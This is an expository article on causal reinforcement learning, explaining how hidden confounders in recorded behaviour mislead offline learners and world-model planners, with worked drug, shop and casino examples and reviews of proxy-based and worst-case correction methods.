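# Causal reinforcement learning, confounded bandits and causal imitation learning, and what they imply for world models

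## Reinforcement learning, causal models and world models

Causal reinforcement learning studies agents that learn to act when a hidden variable may have influenced both the actions in their data and the results. It combines reinforcement learning with causal inference. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its decisions by trying actions and collecting rewards. Causal inference is a set of methods, used in statistics, economics and epidemiology, for separating the effects of an action from what tends to accompany it. The combination matters for world models, the learned predictors an agent can use to look ahead before it acts, because engineers often train them on recordings of people or other machines, and these recordings may leave out people's reasons for acting as they did.

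### Agents, policies and planning

An agent is anything that makes decisions, such as a robot's controller or a program that recommends treatments. At each step, it observes the environment's state s, takes an action a and receives a numerical reward, and the environment then moves to a new state s′. The agent chooses actions according to a policy π, where π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) lists its components: the possible states and actions, a transition probability P(s′ | s, a), a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that what happens next depends on the past only through the present state and action. The agent looks for the policy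 with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of its rewards.

Often the agent observes only part of the state, such as a camera image that shows where a block is but not how heavy it is. The problem is then a partially observable Markov decision process, and the policy has to choose each action based on the history h of past observations and actions.

A multi-armed bandit is the one-step case. There are several actions, or "arms" (the name comes from slot machines), each with its own unknown average reward, and the learner picks one per round. In a contextual bandit it also sees some information before each pick. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, score such a learner by its regret, the reward it loses over T rounds by comparison with always pulling the best arm:

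R(T) = T·μ* − (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_T)

Here μ* is the best arm's average reward and μ_t is the average reward of the arm pulled in round t. If the arms' average rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, a learner that pulls the worse arm 200 times has a regret of 20. Some regret is unavoidable because the learner must try both arms to find the better one. A good learner has sublinear regret, meaning its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows. One simple method explores at random for a fixed number of rounds, then commits to the arm with the highest observed average. The upper confidence bound algorithm instead adds a bonus to each arm's observed average and always pulls the arm with the highest total. An arm's bonus shrinks as that arm is pulled more. Both methods can hold regret to roughly the square root of T, but explore-then-commit does so only if it is given T and the gap between the arms'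 average rewards in advance.

All of that is online learning, in which the agent acts, sees what happens and adjusts. An offline learner has only a fixed dataset and cannot try actions for itself. The behaviour policy is the rule used to choose the actions in the data, and off-policy learning means learning about one policy from data produced by a different one. Imitation learning starts from recordings of an expert, usually without any record of reward. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, uses ordinary supervised learning to predict the expert's action from the recorded observation.

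An agent can also learn a model of its environment and plan with it. Such a model is called a "world model", though the term is loose. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and adopts a definition wide enough to cover video generators and learned simulators. Planning requires a narrower kind of model, a learned predictor of the next state given the current state and an action, p(s′ | s, a). A planner proposes several sequences of actions, uses the model to generate the states that would follow each action, adds up the predicted rewards for each sequence, carries out the first action of the best one and then plans again. A model that only continues video clips, with no input for the action, cannot do this by itself. Even a model with an action input faces a difficulty, because somebody chose the actions in its training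 data for a reason, whereas the planner gives it actions that the agent is considering setting itself.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

A structural causal model is a set of equations that says how each variable is produced from its direct causes and from outside noise. Take a doctor with 1,000 patients, half of them rich and half poor. The rich ones are healthier to begin with, and the doctor gives a certain drug mainly to them. Let Z = 1 stand for a rich patient, X = 1 for the drug and Y = 1 for recovery, and let U₁, U₂ and U₃ be independent random numbers between 0 and 1:

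- Z ← 1 if U₁ < 0.5, otherwise 0
- X ← 1 if U₂ < 0.2 + 0.6Z, otherwise 0
- Y ← 1 if U₃ < 0.4 + 0.4Z − 0.1X, otherwise 0

The arrows are assignments, so the right side produces the left, not the reverse. According to the last line, the drug lowers everyone's chance of recovery by ten percentage points.

The causal graph of this model has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects: Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. If the hospital never recorded wealth, a two-headed arrow between X and Y replaces Z in the graph to mark a hidden confounder (an unrecorded variable that influences both an action and its outcome). The graph contains much less information than the equations. Changing −0.1X to +0.1X would make the drug a good one but leave the graph the same. The graph's assumptions lie in its missing arrows, each of which rules out a direct influence.

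In average numbers, the doctor's records look like this:

| Patients | Took the drug | Of these, recovered | No drug | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich (500) | 400 | 280 (70%) | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Poor (500) | 100 | 30 (30%) | 400 | 160 (40%) |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 310 (62%) | 500 | 240 (48%) |

An observer who only watches the doctor learns the observational distribution, which describes how variables vary together when someone else chooses the actions. In this distribution, P(recovery | drug) is 0.62 and P(recovery | no drug) is 0.48, so the drug looks 14 percentage points better.

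An intervention, written do(X = 1), sets a variable from outside. In the model, it replaces the doctor's equation with X ← 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. If all 1,000 patients take the drug, 350 of the 500 rich patients and 150 of the 500 poor patients recover, so P(recovery | do(drug)) is 0.50. Setting X ← 0 instead gives 0.60. These interventional probabilities reverse the observational ranking of the two options. A policy is also an intervention, but it replaces the doctor's equation with a rule that may still depend on the patient, rather than with a constant.

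da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give the general formulas behind the discrepancy. Both probabilities are weighted averages of the same group rates, here 70% for rich patients on the drug and 30% for poor ones. Watching weights them by P(z | x), the share of each group among those who took the drug: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Intervening weights them by P(z), the share of each group among all patients: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50.

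A counterfactual question asks what would have happened under another action, given what actually happened. For example, suppose a poor patient took the drug and did not recover. Would this patient have recovered without it? Answering takes three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. Abduction infers the noise from the facts. Since the patient did not recover, U₃ was at least 0.3. The action step sets X to 0. Prediction runs the last equation again with the same noise, and the patient recovers if U₃ was below 0.4. Given that U₃ was at least 0.3, the chance of this is 0.1/0.7, or one in seven.

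A slightly different model uses 1 − U₃ in place of U₃ for anyone who takes the drug. It gives the same table and the same interventional probabilities, so even a perfect randomised trial of the drug could not distinguish it from the original model. But the counterfactual answer changes to four in seven.

Bareinboim and colleagues call the three levels of seeing, doing and imagining the Pearl Causal Hierarchy, after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Data from a lower level are not in general enough to answer questions at a higher one, and this has been proved for seeing and doing in a Markov decision process.

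### Back-door adjustment and unmeasured confounding

The 50% and 60% above came from knowing the equations, which nobody in a real hospital does. But the records alone are enough, provided they include wealth. A back-door path is a connection between action and outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the action, as X ← Z → Y does. Back-door adjustment compares cases that are alike in a set of variables that blocks every such path, and then averages over the population. (The set must not include anything that the action itself affects.) In symbols:

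P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

From the table, the recovery rate would be 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50 if everyone took the drug and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.60 if no one did. Inverse propensity weighting gives the same rates. It weights each patient by the inverse of the probability that the doctor would give such a patient the treatment they received. The 280 rich patients who recovered on the drug had an 80% chance of getting it, so they count as 350. The 30 poor patients who recovered on it had a 20% chance, so they count as 150. The total is 500 out of 1,000, or 0.50.

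A quantity is identifiable if it can be computed from the available data and assumptions, given unlimited samples. The drug's effect is identifiable if wealth is recorded, but not if wealth is unrecorded and the graph has the two-headed arrow. In that case, data from a million more patients would only make the estimates of the misleading 62% and 48% more precise.

Recording the confounder is not always enough either. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a hypothetical clinic where the physician gives treatment 1 to every patient whose age, on a scale from 0 to 1, is below 0.8, and treatment 0 to the rest. Patients recover under treatment 0 if their age is below 0.4, and under treatment 1 if it is below a somewhat lower cutoff, say 0.3. In the clinic's records, nobody on treatment 0 recovers and 37.5% of those on treatment 1 do, although treatment 0 would cure 40% of all patients and treatment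 1 only 30%. Even if the clinic recorded age, adjusting for it would fail, because no patient below 0.8 received treatment 0 and so there is no one to compare with the younger patients on treatment 1. The data lack positivity, the condition that each action has some chance of occurring for every kind of case.

Much offline reinforcement learning assumes no unmeasured confounding. Bareinboim and colleagues state this assumption in two parts. The learner's available history must include every variable in the model that directly influenced an action, and the noise affecting the action must be independent of the noise affecting everything else. If both parts hold, conditioning on the history and the action gives the same answer as setting the action. The assumption is hard to check from the data alone. Recovery rates of 62% and 48%, for example, are what an effective drug would produce with no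 confounder.

An agent that randomises its own actions satisfies the assumption of no unobserved confounding. If a program flips a coin to decide each patient's treatment, the doctor's equation is replaced by X ← coin. The coin flip doesn't depend on wealth or health, so patients who get the drug differ from those who don't only by chance. According to Bareinboim and colleagues, the statistician Ronald Fisher came to randomised experiments through a similar problem. Farmers tended to put pesticide on their best land, which made the pesticide look better than it was. The coin need not be fair, and the agent's choice may depend on what it observes, as long as those observations are logged. If any of them is left out, the log becomes confounded for whoever learns from it next, even though a machine made every choice.

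Recorded human behaviour has no such guarantee. A doctor may notice how a patient walks into the room, and a driver may see a pedestrian's glance that the car's sensors miss. The resulting bias can make an action look better or worse than it is. In an example from da Costa Cunha and colleagues, experienced doctors prescribe aggressive treatment when they sense a severe condition, so a treatment that helps looks harmful.

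*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026), a paper on world models for robot arms, distinguishes partial observability from confounding, which occurs only when unrecorded information influences the behaviour policy. A block's weight may be unknown and may strongly affect where the block slides, but it does not confound the data if the robot chose its push from the recorded history alone, because the weight could then affect the choice only through that history. By the same reasoning, a world model that reads only the latest camera frame can be confounded if the controller that chose the actions also used earlier frames.

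### What "causal" means in "causal world model"

Researchers call world models "causal" for different reasons, and evidence that a model is causal in one sense may not show that it is causal in another. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, find that even without "causal", the term "world model" conflates a predictor, a representation and a causal model.

The least demanding meaning is interventional accuracy, which requires the model to be correct about actions the agent sets itself, so that its p(s′ | h, a) matches p(s′ | h, do(a)). Yang and colleagues prove that the observed and interventional transitions coincide wherever the data have support, if there is no hidden confounding of the action. The key step in the proof is that, given the history, the robot's action reveals nothing further about the hidden physics, so the hidden physics gets the same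 weights in both calculations. Kori and Russo likewise conclude that a learned transition describes the effect of acting if the actions were random or unconfounded given the state, and is otherwise "only a predictive conditional". Architecture does not determine which of these a model learns. The same plain neural network would put recovery on the drug at 50% if trained on coin-flip prescriptions and at 62% if trained on the doctor's records without wealth.

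Other authors use "causal world model" to mean a model with a causal graph over the variables inside the state. In *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025), the agent intervenes on parts of the environment, for instance by setting "door open" to true, to find out which variables affect which. In a tabletop scene, the graph might run from gripper to red block to blue block. A model that represents contact and the transfer of force as separate mechanisms might still work in a scene with more blocks or a different layout, though Yang and colleagues present causal structure as a hypothesis about what stays stable. Explicit causal structure includes such graphs, as well as variables that stand for hidden confounders, whether built in or learned as separate objects. Implicit causal knowledge is causal information that can be recovered from an agent's behaviour or weights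 although nobody built in a graph. A graph over the state does not guarantee interventional accuracy. One could draw every arrow between blood pressure, heart rate and recovery correctly and still misjudge a drug's effect, because the doctor's choice of which patients to treat was confounded.

The most demanding meaning is the ability to answer counterfactual questions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that two rollouts under different actions can both look plausible yet fail as a counterfactual pair if the hidden background differs between them. Without a sound estimate of that background, it argues, the result is "only conditional generation with causal language attached". Yang and colleagues show that data in which each situation plays out only once can determine the average effect of switching actions, but not how often the switch does harm. In the first version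 of the drug model, the drug prevents 10% of poor patients from recovering and helps none. In the altered version, it prevents 40% from recovering and rescues 30%. The recovery rate falls by ten percentage points in both versions. A planner that maximises expected recoveries therefore needs only interventional accuracy, but one with a limit on the harm it may do to individuals would need to distinguish the two versions.

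Some definitions require all of these properties. *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence* (2026), for example, reserves the term "causal world model" for a learned approximation of the structural causal model itself, which would have them all if it were correct. Few experiments test for more than one of these properties.

### Causal reinforcement learning as a four-part task

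Deng and colleagues use "causal reinforcement learning" as an umbrella term for methods that add assumptions or prior knowledge about causal mechanisms, including work on generalisation, explanation and fairness as well as confounding. Bareinboim and colleagues give a more precise account, in which a task has four parts: how the learner gathers data (by watching or by acting), what structure it assumes, which policies it may choose from, and what counts as reward. A merit of this scheme is that it also covers ordinary reinforcement learning and makes the causal assumption behind it explicit, so readers can dispute it.

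The drug problem can appear as three different tasks. In each, the permitted policies are "drug for everyone" and "drug for no one", and the reward is recovery.

| Task | Data | Assumed structure | Estimated recovery: drug / no drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy learning, wealth not recorded | Watching the doctor | No unmeasured confounding (false here) | 62% / 48% |
| Online learning | Acting, by coin flip | None beyond the order of events | 50% / 60% |
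| Causal identification, wealth recorded | Watching the doctor | The causal graph | 50% / 60% |

The set of permitted policies limits how well an agent can perform. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a two-stage treatment in which the right second step depends only on the patient's initial condition. A policy that uses the initial condition always succeeds, while one that uses only the current condition succeeds half the time if the two conditions are independent. Policies can also use less obvious inputs. A well-known casino example depends on one of these, the slot machine a gambler was about to choose. In imitation learning, the learner observes the expert's actions but not the reward.

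## Proofs about what recorded behaviour can teach a planner

In the drug example, a hidden variable misled anyone who used the doctor's records to decide how to act, and more records would not have helped. Planning involves many decisions in a row, and Bareinboim and colleagues prove that even a recording with thousands of transitions from state to state need not reveal the hidden variable. Their Proposition 1 concerns Markov decision processes in which hidden variables may influence the recorded actions. For every such environment, there is another with the same recorded transition probabilities and average rewards that responds differently once the learner sets the actions itself. Proposition 2 shows that for every such environment there is also another that responds identically to the learner's own actions but produces different records when someone else acts.

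### A shop with a well-informed manager

Their example is a shop. Each day the stock is low (S = 0) or full (S = 1), the manager reorders (X = 1) or does not (X = 0), and the day brings a profit (Y = 1) or none (Y = 0). The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or": a chain of terms joined by it equals 1 if an odd number of them are 1. With S′ for the next day's stock and ∨ for "or", the equations are:

- X ← S ⊕ U₁
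- Y ← S ⊕ X ⊕ U₁ ⊕ U₃
- S′ ← (S ∨ X) ⊕ U₁ ⊕ U₂

The three hidden variables take new, independent values every day, with P(U₁ = 1) = 0.1, P(U₂ = 1) = 0.1 and P(U₃ = 1) = 0.9. The story is only a memory aid, since on most days the equations give a reward for reordering when the stock is already full.

Nine days in ten are ordinary (U₁ = 0), and on those days the right decision is X = S. On the other days (U₁ = 1), the right decision is the opposite. The right decision brings a profit 90% of the time and the wrong one 10% of the time. The manager can tell which kind of day it is and always decides correctly. The shop's log contains S, X and Y but not U₁.

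When we substitute the manager's rule into the equation for Y, S and U₁ each appear twice and cancel, which leaves Y = U₃. The average reward in the log is therefore 0.9 for every combination of stock and order. With a discount factor of 0.9, a steady 0.9 per day is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, so solving the recorded decision process gives every action in every state a value of 9.

A learner that takes over the shop cannot see U₁. If it always sets X = S, it decides correctly only on ordinary days, and its profit rate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it always does the opposite, the rate is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

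| Learner's rule | Profit rate in the log | Profit rate when the learner acts | Value according to the log | Value when the learner acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = S | 0.9 | 0.82 | 9 | 8.2 |
| X ≠ S | 0.9 | 0.18 | 9 | 1.8 |

The manager's own value is 9, which no policy without access to U₁ can match. U₁ is new each day, so neither the stock nor the shop's whole history helps to predict it, and such a policy can earn at most 0.82 per day.

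Bareinboim and colleagues print the probabilities of U₁ and U₃ the other way round, as 0.9 and 0.1. Their equations then give a recorded profit rate of 0.1 and a value of 1, as their text states. But their table of recorded action values has 9 in every cell, which requires the probabilities used here. With the printed probabilities, the manager always decides wrongly and earns 1, while a learner that sets X = S earns 8.2. In both versions, all actions have the same recorded value, although their values differ greatly for a learner that acts.

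Proposition 1 promises a second environment with the same log. One such environment keeps the manager's rule and changes the other two equations, with ∧ for "and":

- Y ← U₃
- S′ ← (S ∧ X) ⊕ U₂

In this twin shop the manager's decisions have no effect on profit, and U₁ is a mere whim. The log is nevertheless the same. Profit equals U₃ in both shops. As for the stock, the manager's rule means that U₁ = S ⊕ X on every recorded day of the original shop, and substituting this into the original equation for S′ turns it into the twin's. Every sequence of stocks, orders and profits therefore has the same probability in both shops. Yet any policy at all is worth 9 in the twin, whereas in the original a policy can be worth as little as 1.8. (The twin printed in the paper has S′ ← S ⊕ U₂, which gives the wrong recorded transition after a day with full stock and no order.)

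The trick works because the log never shows what would have happened on a given day if the manager had placed the other order. A second environment can differ in those unseen outcomes and still produce the same log.

The proof of Proposition 2 uses a third shop, where profit is S ⊕ X ⊕ U₃ and U₃ equals 1 with probability 0.82. A learner that runs this shop sees the same rates as before, 0.82 and 0.18. But U₁ no longer affects profit, so a manager who responds to it earns 0.82 on nine days in ten and 0.18 on the tenth, or 0.756 on average instead of 0.9. The learner therefore cannot tell from experience of its own actions whether the manager knows something useful.

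### Why a perfect fit gives no warning

Engineers often check whether a state description leaves something out by testing whether earlier history improves the predictions. In the shop, given today's stock and order, the past does not help predict today's profit or tomorrow's stock, either in the log or when the learner acts. The Markov property therefore holds in both the observational and the interventional distributions, although the probabilities differ between them.

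Testing on held-out data fails for a similar reason. The held-out days come from the same manager, so a world model that has learned the log perfectly will pass. Its reward predictor could ignore the action altogether and still achieve the best possible score. (World models also come to ignore actions for reasons unrelated to confounding.)

The exact tie depends on the numbers in the example, and a small change makes the worse rule look better. Suppose the right decision on the unusual days brings a profit 95% of the time instead of 90%. In the log, orders with X ≠ S now have a profit rate of 0.95, and orders with X = S have a rate of 0.9. A planner that relies on these rates always sets X ≠ S, with a predicted value of 9.5. The actual value is 1.85, compared with 8.2 for X = S.

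### The causal hierarchy theorem

The shop is one case of the causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved for structural causal models in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. For almost every such model, complete knowledge of the observational distribution is not enough to answer every question about interventions, and complete knowledge of all interventions is not enough to answer every counterfactual question. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from a continuous range has probability zero of being one. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright had used the motto "no causes in, no causes out" for the same idea.

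In the twin shop, the log is an entirely reliable guide to action, so it doesn't follow that almost every environment is confounded. But someone who has only the log cannot know which shop it came from. To choose between them, a learner needs an experiment or a causal assumption, and either can be simple. A learner that tried both orders for a few weeks would notice the difference between 0.82 and 0.18. Assuming that no hidden variable affects both order and outcome would also decide the question, but wrongly if the log came from the original shop.

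### A planner that trusts the fitted model

A world model trained on the shop's log learns the recorded transitions as well as the recorded rewards. After a day with full stock and no order, the recorded chance of full stock the next day is 10%. If the learner decides not to order on a full-stock day, the chance is 82%. The two differ because the manager skips an order at full stock only when U₁ = 1, and U₁ also affects the next day's stock. When the planner simulates skipping the order, the model predicts the next day's stock as if the day were one of the unusual ones with U₁ = 1, even though the planner's choice doesn't change U₁. Each later step of the simulation repeats the error, starting from a state that the previous step already got wrong.

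*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) trains models for planning that generate a video of what follows from a scene and an action. It explicitly makes the necessary assumption, stating conditions under which the fitted prediction equals the interventional one, and then proves an upper bound on the planner's regret. The bound's main term is the model's error on the training distribution multiplied by a measure of how far the planner and the best possible planner differ on actions that are rare in the data. From this bound, the paper derives a certificate, computed from the recordings alone, for deciding when to trust the model. In simulated tabletop pushing, decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, and those that failed had 0.38.

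The certificate is useful against model error and thin data, but it depends on the assumption. In the shop, treated as a one-step problem, even the rule X ≠ S would pass, although it loses 0.64 per day. It would pass because the model's error on held-out days is zero, both orders occur in both states, and the model predicts no gain from switching to any other action.

### Inverse propensity weighting

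Inverse propensity weighting, which gave the drug's true recovery rates from the doctor's records, extends from one decision to many. Bareinboim and colleagues give the formula for a sequence of H decisions, where R is the total reward:

E_π[R] = Σ E[R | s₁, x₁, …, s_H, x_H] · P(s₁, x₁, …, s_H, x_H) · ∏ᵢ π(xᵢ | sᵢ) / P(xᵢ | s₁, x₁, …, sᵢ)

The sum runs over all possible histories. Each term multiplies the average reward after a history by how often that history occurs in the data, and then by a product that corrects for the change of policy. For each step, the product includes the new policy's probability of the action divided by the behaviour policy's probability, called the propensity. Histories that the new policy would produce more often than the behaviour policy therefore get more weight.

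The formula is valid if there is no unmeasured confounding and positivity holds, after each history, for every action the new policy might take. The shop meets the positivity condition, as far as its log shows, but has unmeasured confounding. The manager chose X ≠ S on 10% of days, so each of those days gets a weight of 10. The profit rate on those days was 0.9, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.9, five times the true 0.18.

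Even when both conditions hold, long plans are hard to evaluate by weighting. A ten-day plan that always sets X ≠ S agrees with the manager's choices in one ten-day stretch out of ten billion, and that stretch would get a weight of ten billion. Learners therefore often use dynamic programming, which starts from the last decision and works backwards, estimating the value of each action from the values one step later. Bareinboim and colleagues show that weighting and dynamic programming agree given unlimited data. In a constructed two-stage treatment problem, both give 0.6757 for one policy, in line with the value computed directly from the equations.

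Rearranging the formula cancels the propensities and leaves a product of recorded transition probabilities and the new policy's action probabilities, which is what a planner computes when it rolls a fitted model forward. Planning with a learned world model therefore depends on the same assumption about confounding as reweighting the log. Training the model on reweighted data, as Kim and colleagues do to improve its accuracy on rare actions, does not remove the need for that assumption. Their weights compare how often a uniform policy and the behaviour policy would choose an action in a given scene, so they correct for the action's rarity but not for any hidden reason it was chosen.

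### Recording the reason, or randomising the action

The most direct remedy is to record the confounder, so that back-door adjustment works within each state. However, *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) notes that recording every relevant factor can be expensive or impossible.

In the shop, as in the clinic that chose treatments by age, adding the confounder to the log would not be enough. The manager always makes the right decision, so the log contains no ordinary day with X ≠ S and no unusual day with X = S. Positivity therefore fails once U₁ is included, although it held for the stock alone. An expert's occasional mistakes can make the data more useful by supplying these missing cases. If the manager sometimes misjudged the day, the log would show X = S earning 0.9 on ordinary days and 0.1 on unusual ones, and weighting these rates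 by 0.9 and 0.1 would give the correct 0.82.

Researchers can also add mistakes to demonstrations on purpose. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026) mix a fraction σ of random actions into an expert's policy and train world models on the result. In three coordination tasks, the models' errors under unfamiliar policies fell as σ rose, by up to a factor of about 100 when the new policy was adversarial. Across 1,240 trained models, the quality of the learned causal graph was unrelated to performance once σ was fixed.

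The randomness in these tasks may help in two ways, by reducing confounding and by adding actions that the experts would not have taken. Ghosh and colleagues describe the agents' hidden intentions as confounders, but in their equations an intention influences only the agent's action and never the next state directly. If the model is given the full state and everyone's actions, the second benefit is therefore the main one. When a hidden variable affects the outcome, a little noise improves the data but does not fully correct them. If a coin decides the shop's orders on one day in five, the log gives profit rates of 0.89 for X = S and 0.50 for X ≠ S. The ranking is correct, but the rates are still far from the true values of 0.82 and 0.18, because the average still includes the days when the manager chose the orders. If the log marked the days the coin decided, a learner could use those alone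 and obtain the right rates.

### Proxies for a hidden state

Sometimes nobody recorded the confounder but it left traces. A proxy is a recorded variable that carries information about a hidden one, as a series of blood-pressure readings does about a patient's frailty. In a partially observed decision process, past and present observations can serve as proxies for the hidden state that influenced the behaviour policy. (Instrumental variables, which shift the action but affect the outcome only through it, are another possibility.)

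Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, apply this idea to planning. Consider a table of the probabilities of today's reading given yesterday's, for one particular treatment. It is the product of two tables that nobody can see: the hidden state given yesterday's reading, and today's reading given the hidden state. If the tables are invertible as matrices, one can multiply and divide observed tables so that the unseen ones cancel. Writing O for an unspecified reading, o for a particular one and x for an action, the observed tables combine into a weight matrix for each step k:

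W_k = P(O_k | O_{k−1}, x_k)⁻¹ · P(O_k, o_{k−1} | O_{k−2}, x_{k−1})

The probability of a reward r at time t under a new policy π is then

P_π(r) = Σ [∏ₖ π(x_k | o_k)] · P(r, o_t | O_{t−1}, x_t) · W_t · W_{t−1} ⋯ W₀

where the sum runs over all sequences of readings and actions up to t. Everything except π comes from the records, and the hidden state no longer appears. (The first step needs an extra observation from before the start as its proxy.)

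Instead of assuming no unmeasured confounding, the method assumes invertibility, which requires that different hidden states lead to sufficiently different readings. As Venkatesh and Malikopoulos point out, this assumption fails if the hidden variable takes a new, independent value at each step, because earlier observations then carry no information about it. It therefore fails in the shop, where U₁ is new every day. The method suits lasting hidden traits, such as frailty, better than passing ones, such as what a driver noticed at a junction.

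Their test is a simulated intensive-care unit with four recorded health states, three levels of treatment and a risk profile, high or low, that stays the same for nine hours. The simulated doctor can see the profile, but it is hidden from the learner. A model fitted in the ordinary way predicted one step well, but its errors built up quickly over longer sequences. The corrected model had smaller errors from the second step onwards, though the policy learned with it had an expected return only about 1.4% higher.

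This work has two limitations for a builder of world models. The proxy formula corrects the predicted reward but not the transition model, which still averages over the hidden profile according to how often each profile occurs with the doctor's action in the records. The condition in the proof also cannot hold in the simulated unit. Four health states and two risk profiles make eight hidden states, and a table that links eight states to four readings is not square, so it has no inverse. The proxies would need at least eight distinguishable values. A program can still compute the formula, which uses only tables of readings, but the proof no longer guarantees a correct answer.

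da Costa Cunha and colleagues also tested a proxy-based method, on confounded benchmarks of their own design, and report 65% higher reward.

### Planning for the worst case

Without a recorded confounder or a good proxy, a learner can still ask how bad an action could be, given the log. The same reasoning produces bounds on the rewards of bandit arms. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to long sequences of decisions. Their equation sets a floor Q(s, x) under the value of taking action x in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards:

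Q(s, x) = P(x | s) · [R(s, x) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, x) V(s′)] + (1 − P(x | s)) · [a + γ min V(s′)]

Here R and T are the recorded average reward and transition probabilities, V(s′) is the highest floor among the actions in state s′, and a is the lowest possible reward. The first bracket covers the times the behaviour policy chose x, when the log records the results. The second covers the other times, when the log doesn't show what x would have done, so it uses the lowest reward and the worst next state. The only extra assumption is that rewards lie within a known range.

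In the shop, the floor is 8.1 for X = S and 7.38 for X ≠ S. The true values, if the learner sets X = S on all later days, are 8.2 and 7.56. The method therefore picks the right rule and nearly recovers its value. With the probabilities printed by Bareinboim and colleagues, it picks the wrong rule, because the manager in that version usually orders X ≠ S and the floor tends to be higher for actions that appear often in the log. The learner ends up with 1.8, above its guaranteed floor of 0.9 but far below the 8.2 it could have had. A worst-case guarantee therefore does not ensure a good choice, and the method does best when the recorded agent was competent.

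Li and colleagues built this floor into a deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm that trains a neural network to estimate action values, and tested it on twelve Atari games. A skilled program that saw the whole screen supplied the demonstrations, but the learners saw a screen with parts masked. In Pong, the mask hid the opponent's paddle. The demonstrator tends to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so a learner that cannot see the opponent overestimates the value of central shots.

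Each learner trained for a million steps, with five repetitions per game. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, the causal version averaged 1.04 and beat the demonstrator in seven of the twelve games. Two ordinary DQNs trained on the demonstrations averaged 0.10 and 0.09, and one that played the masked games itself averaged 0.13. In Pong, the causal version scored 21.0 and the ordinary DQN scored about −20.8.

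The gap is very large, but confounding may not account for all of it. Even when nothing is hidden, a DQN that learns from another player's games tends to overestimate actions that player rarely took. The floor corrects this too, because it gives rare actions low values. The main comparison has no runs on demonstrations with unmasked screens, which would help to separate the two effects. It also lacks an agent that simply copies the demonstrator, an important baseline for a method that favours the demonstrator's usual actions. Li and colleagues chose masks that left a good strategy available, such as watching only the ball and one's own paddle in Pong. The learner that played the masked games itself began to improve after about three million steps, so its low score partly reflects the short training.

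### The size of the bias

Proposition 1 guarantees that two environments with the same log can respond differently to the learner's actions, but it sets no minimum size for the difference. Suppose the right decision in the shop brought a profit on 51% of days and the wrong one on 49%. The log would show 0.51 for every action, and a learner would earn 0.508 with X = S and 0.492 with X ≠ S. The proposition still holds, but the planner's choice between these two rules would hardly matter.

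Li and colleagues call unobserved confounding "a pervasive property of real-world RL" and extend the warning to robots trained on internet videos and language models trained on human preferences. There are good reasons to expect hidden influences in such data. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026), for instance, points to demonstrations recorded in controlled settings with sensors that the learner will lack. But a hidden influence can be weak or strong. In the Atari games and the simulated clinic, the experimenters created the confounder and could make it as strong as they liked. To measure the bias in a real data set, one would need two kinds of data from the same environment, one with decisions that people made for their own reasons and one with decisions made by the learner or by coin flip.

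## Constructed bandit problems with a hidden common cause

In *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015), Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl constructed a problem in which neither observational nor experimental data alone is enough to show how to act. Gamblers in their imaginary casino win 15% of the time when they choose their own slot machine and 30% when a coin chooses for them. A simple rule would win 45% of the time, but standard bandit algorithms never find it.

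### The greedy casino

A gambler arrives at machine 1 and either plays it or moves to machine 2 beside it. In Bareinboim and colleagues' version of the story, sober gamblers avoid a blinking machine and drunk gamblers prefer one. Let D = 1 if the gambler is drunk and B = 1 if machine 1 is blinking. Each variable is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The gambler is inclined to play machine 1 if D = B and machine 2 if D ≠ B. Gamblers do not notice that drink or the lights affect this inclination.

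The casino has studied these habits. Its machines use sensors to detect drunkenness and adjust the chance of a win. A dagger marks the machine that the gambler is inclined to play.

| | Sober, not blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, not blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 10% † | 50% | 40% | 20% † |
| Machine 2 | 50% | 10% † | 20% † | 40% |

Gamblers who lean towards machine 1 are either sober in front of a dark machine or drunk in front of a blinking one, and the two cases are equally common. If they follow their inclination, they therefore win (10% + 20%)/2 = 15% of the time. The same calculation gives 15% for machine 2.

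By law, the machines must pay out at least 30% of the time. State inspectors recruit gamblers on the casino floor, pay them to play a randomly chosen machine and record the results. The random choice doesn't depend on whether the gambler is drunk or the lights are blinking, so machine 1 wins (10% + 50% + 40% + 20%)/4 = 30% of the time, and so does machine 2. The casino passes the inspection, although its ordinary customers win only 15% of the time.

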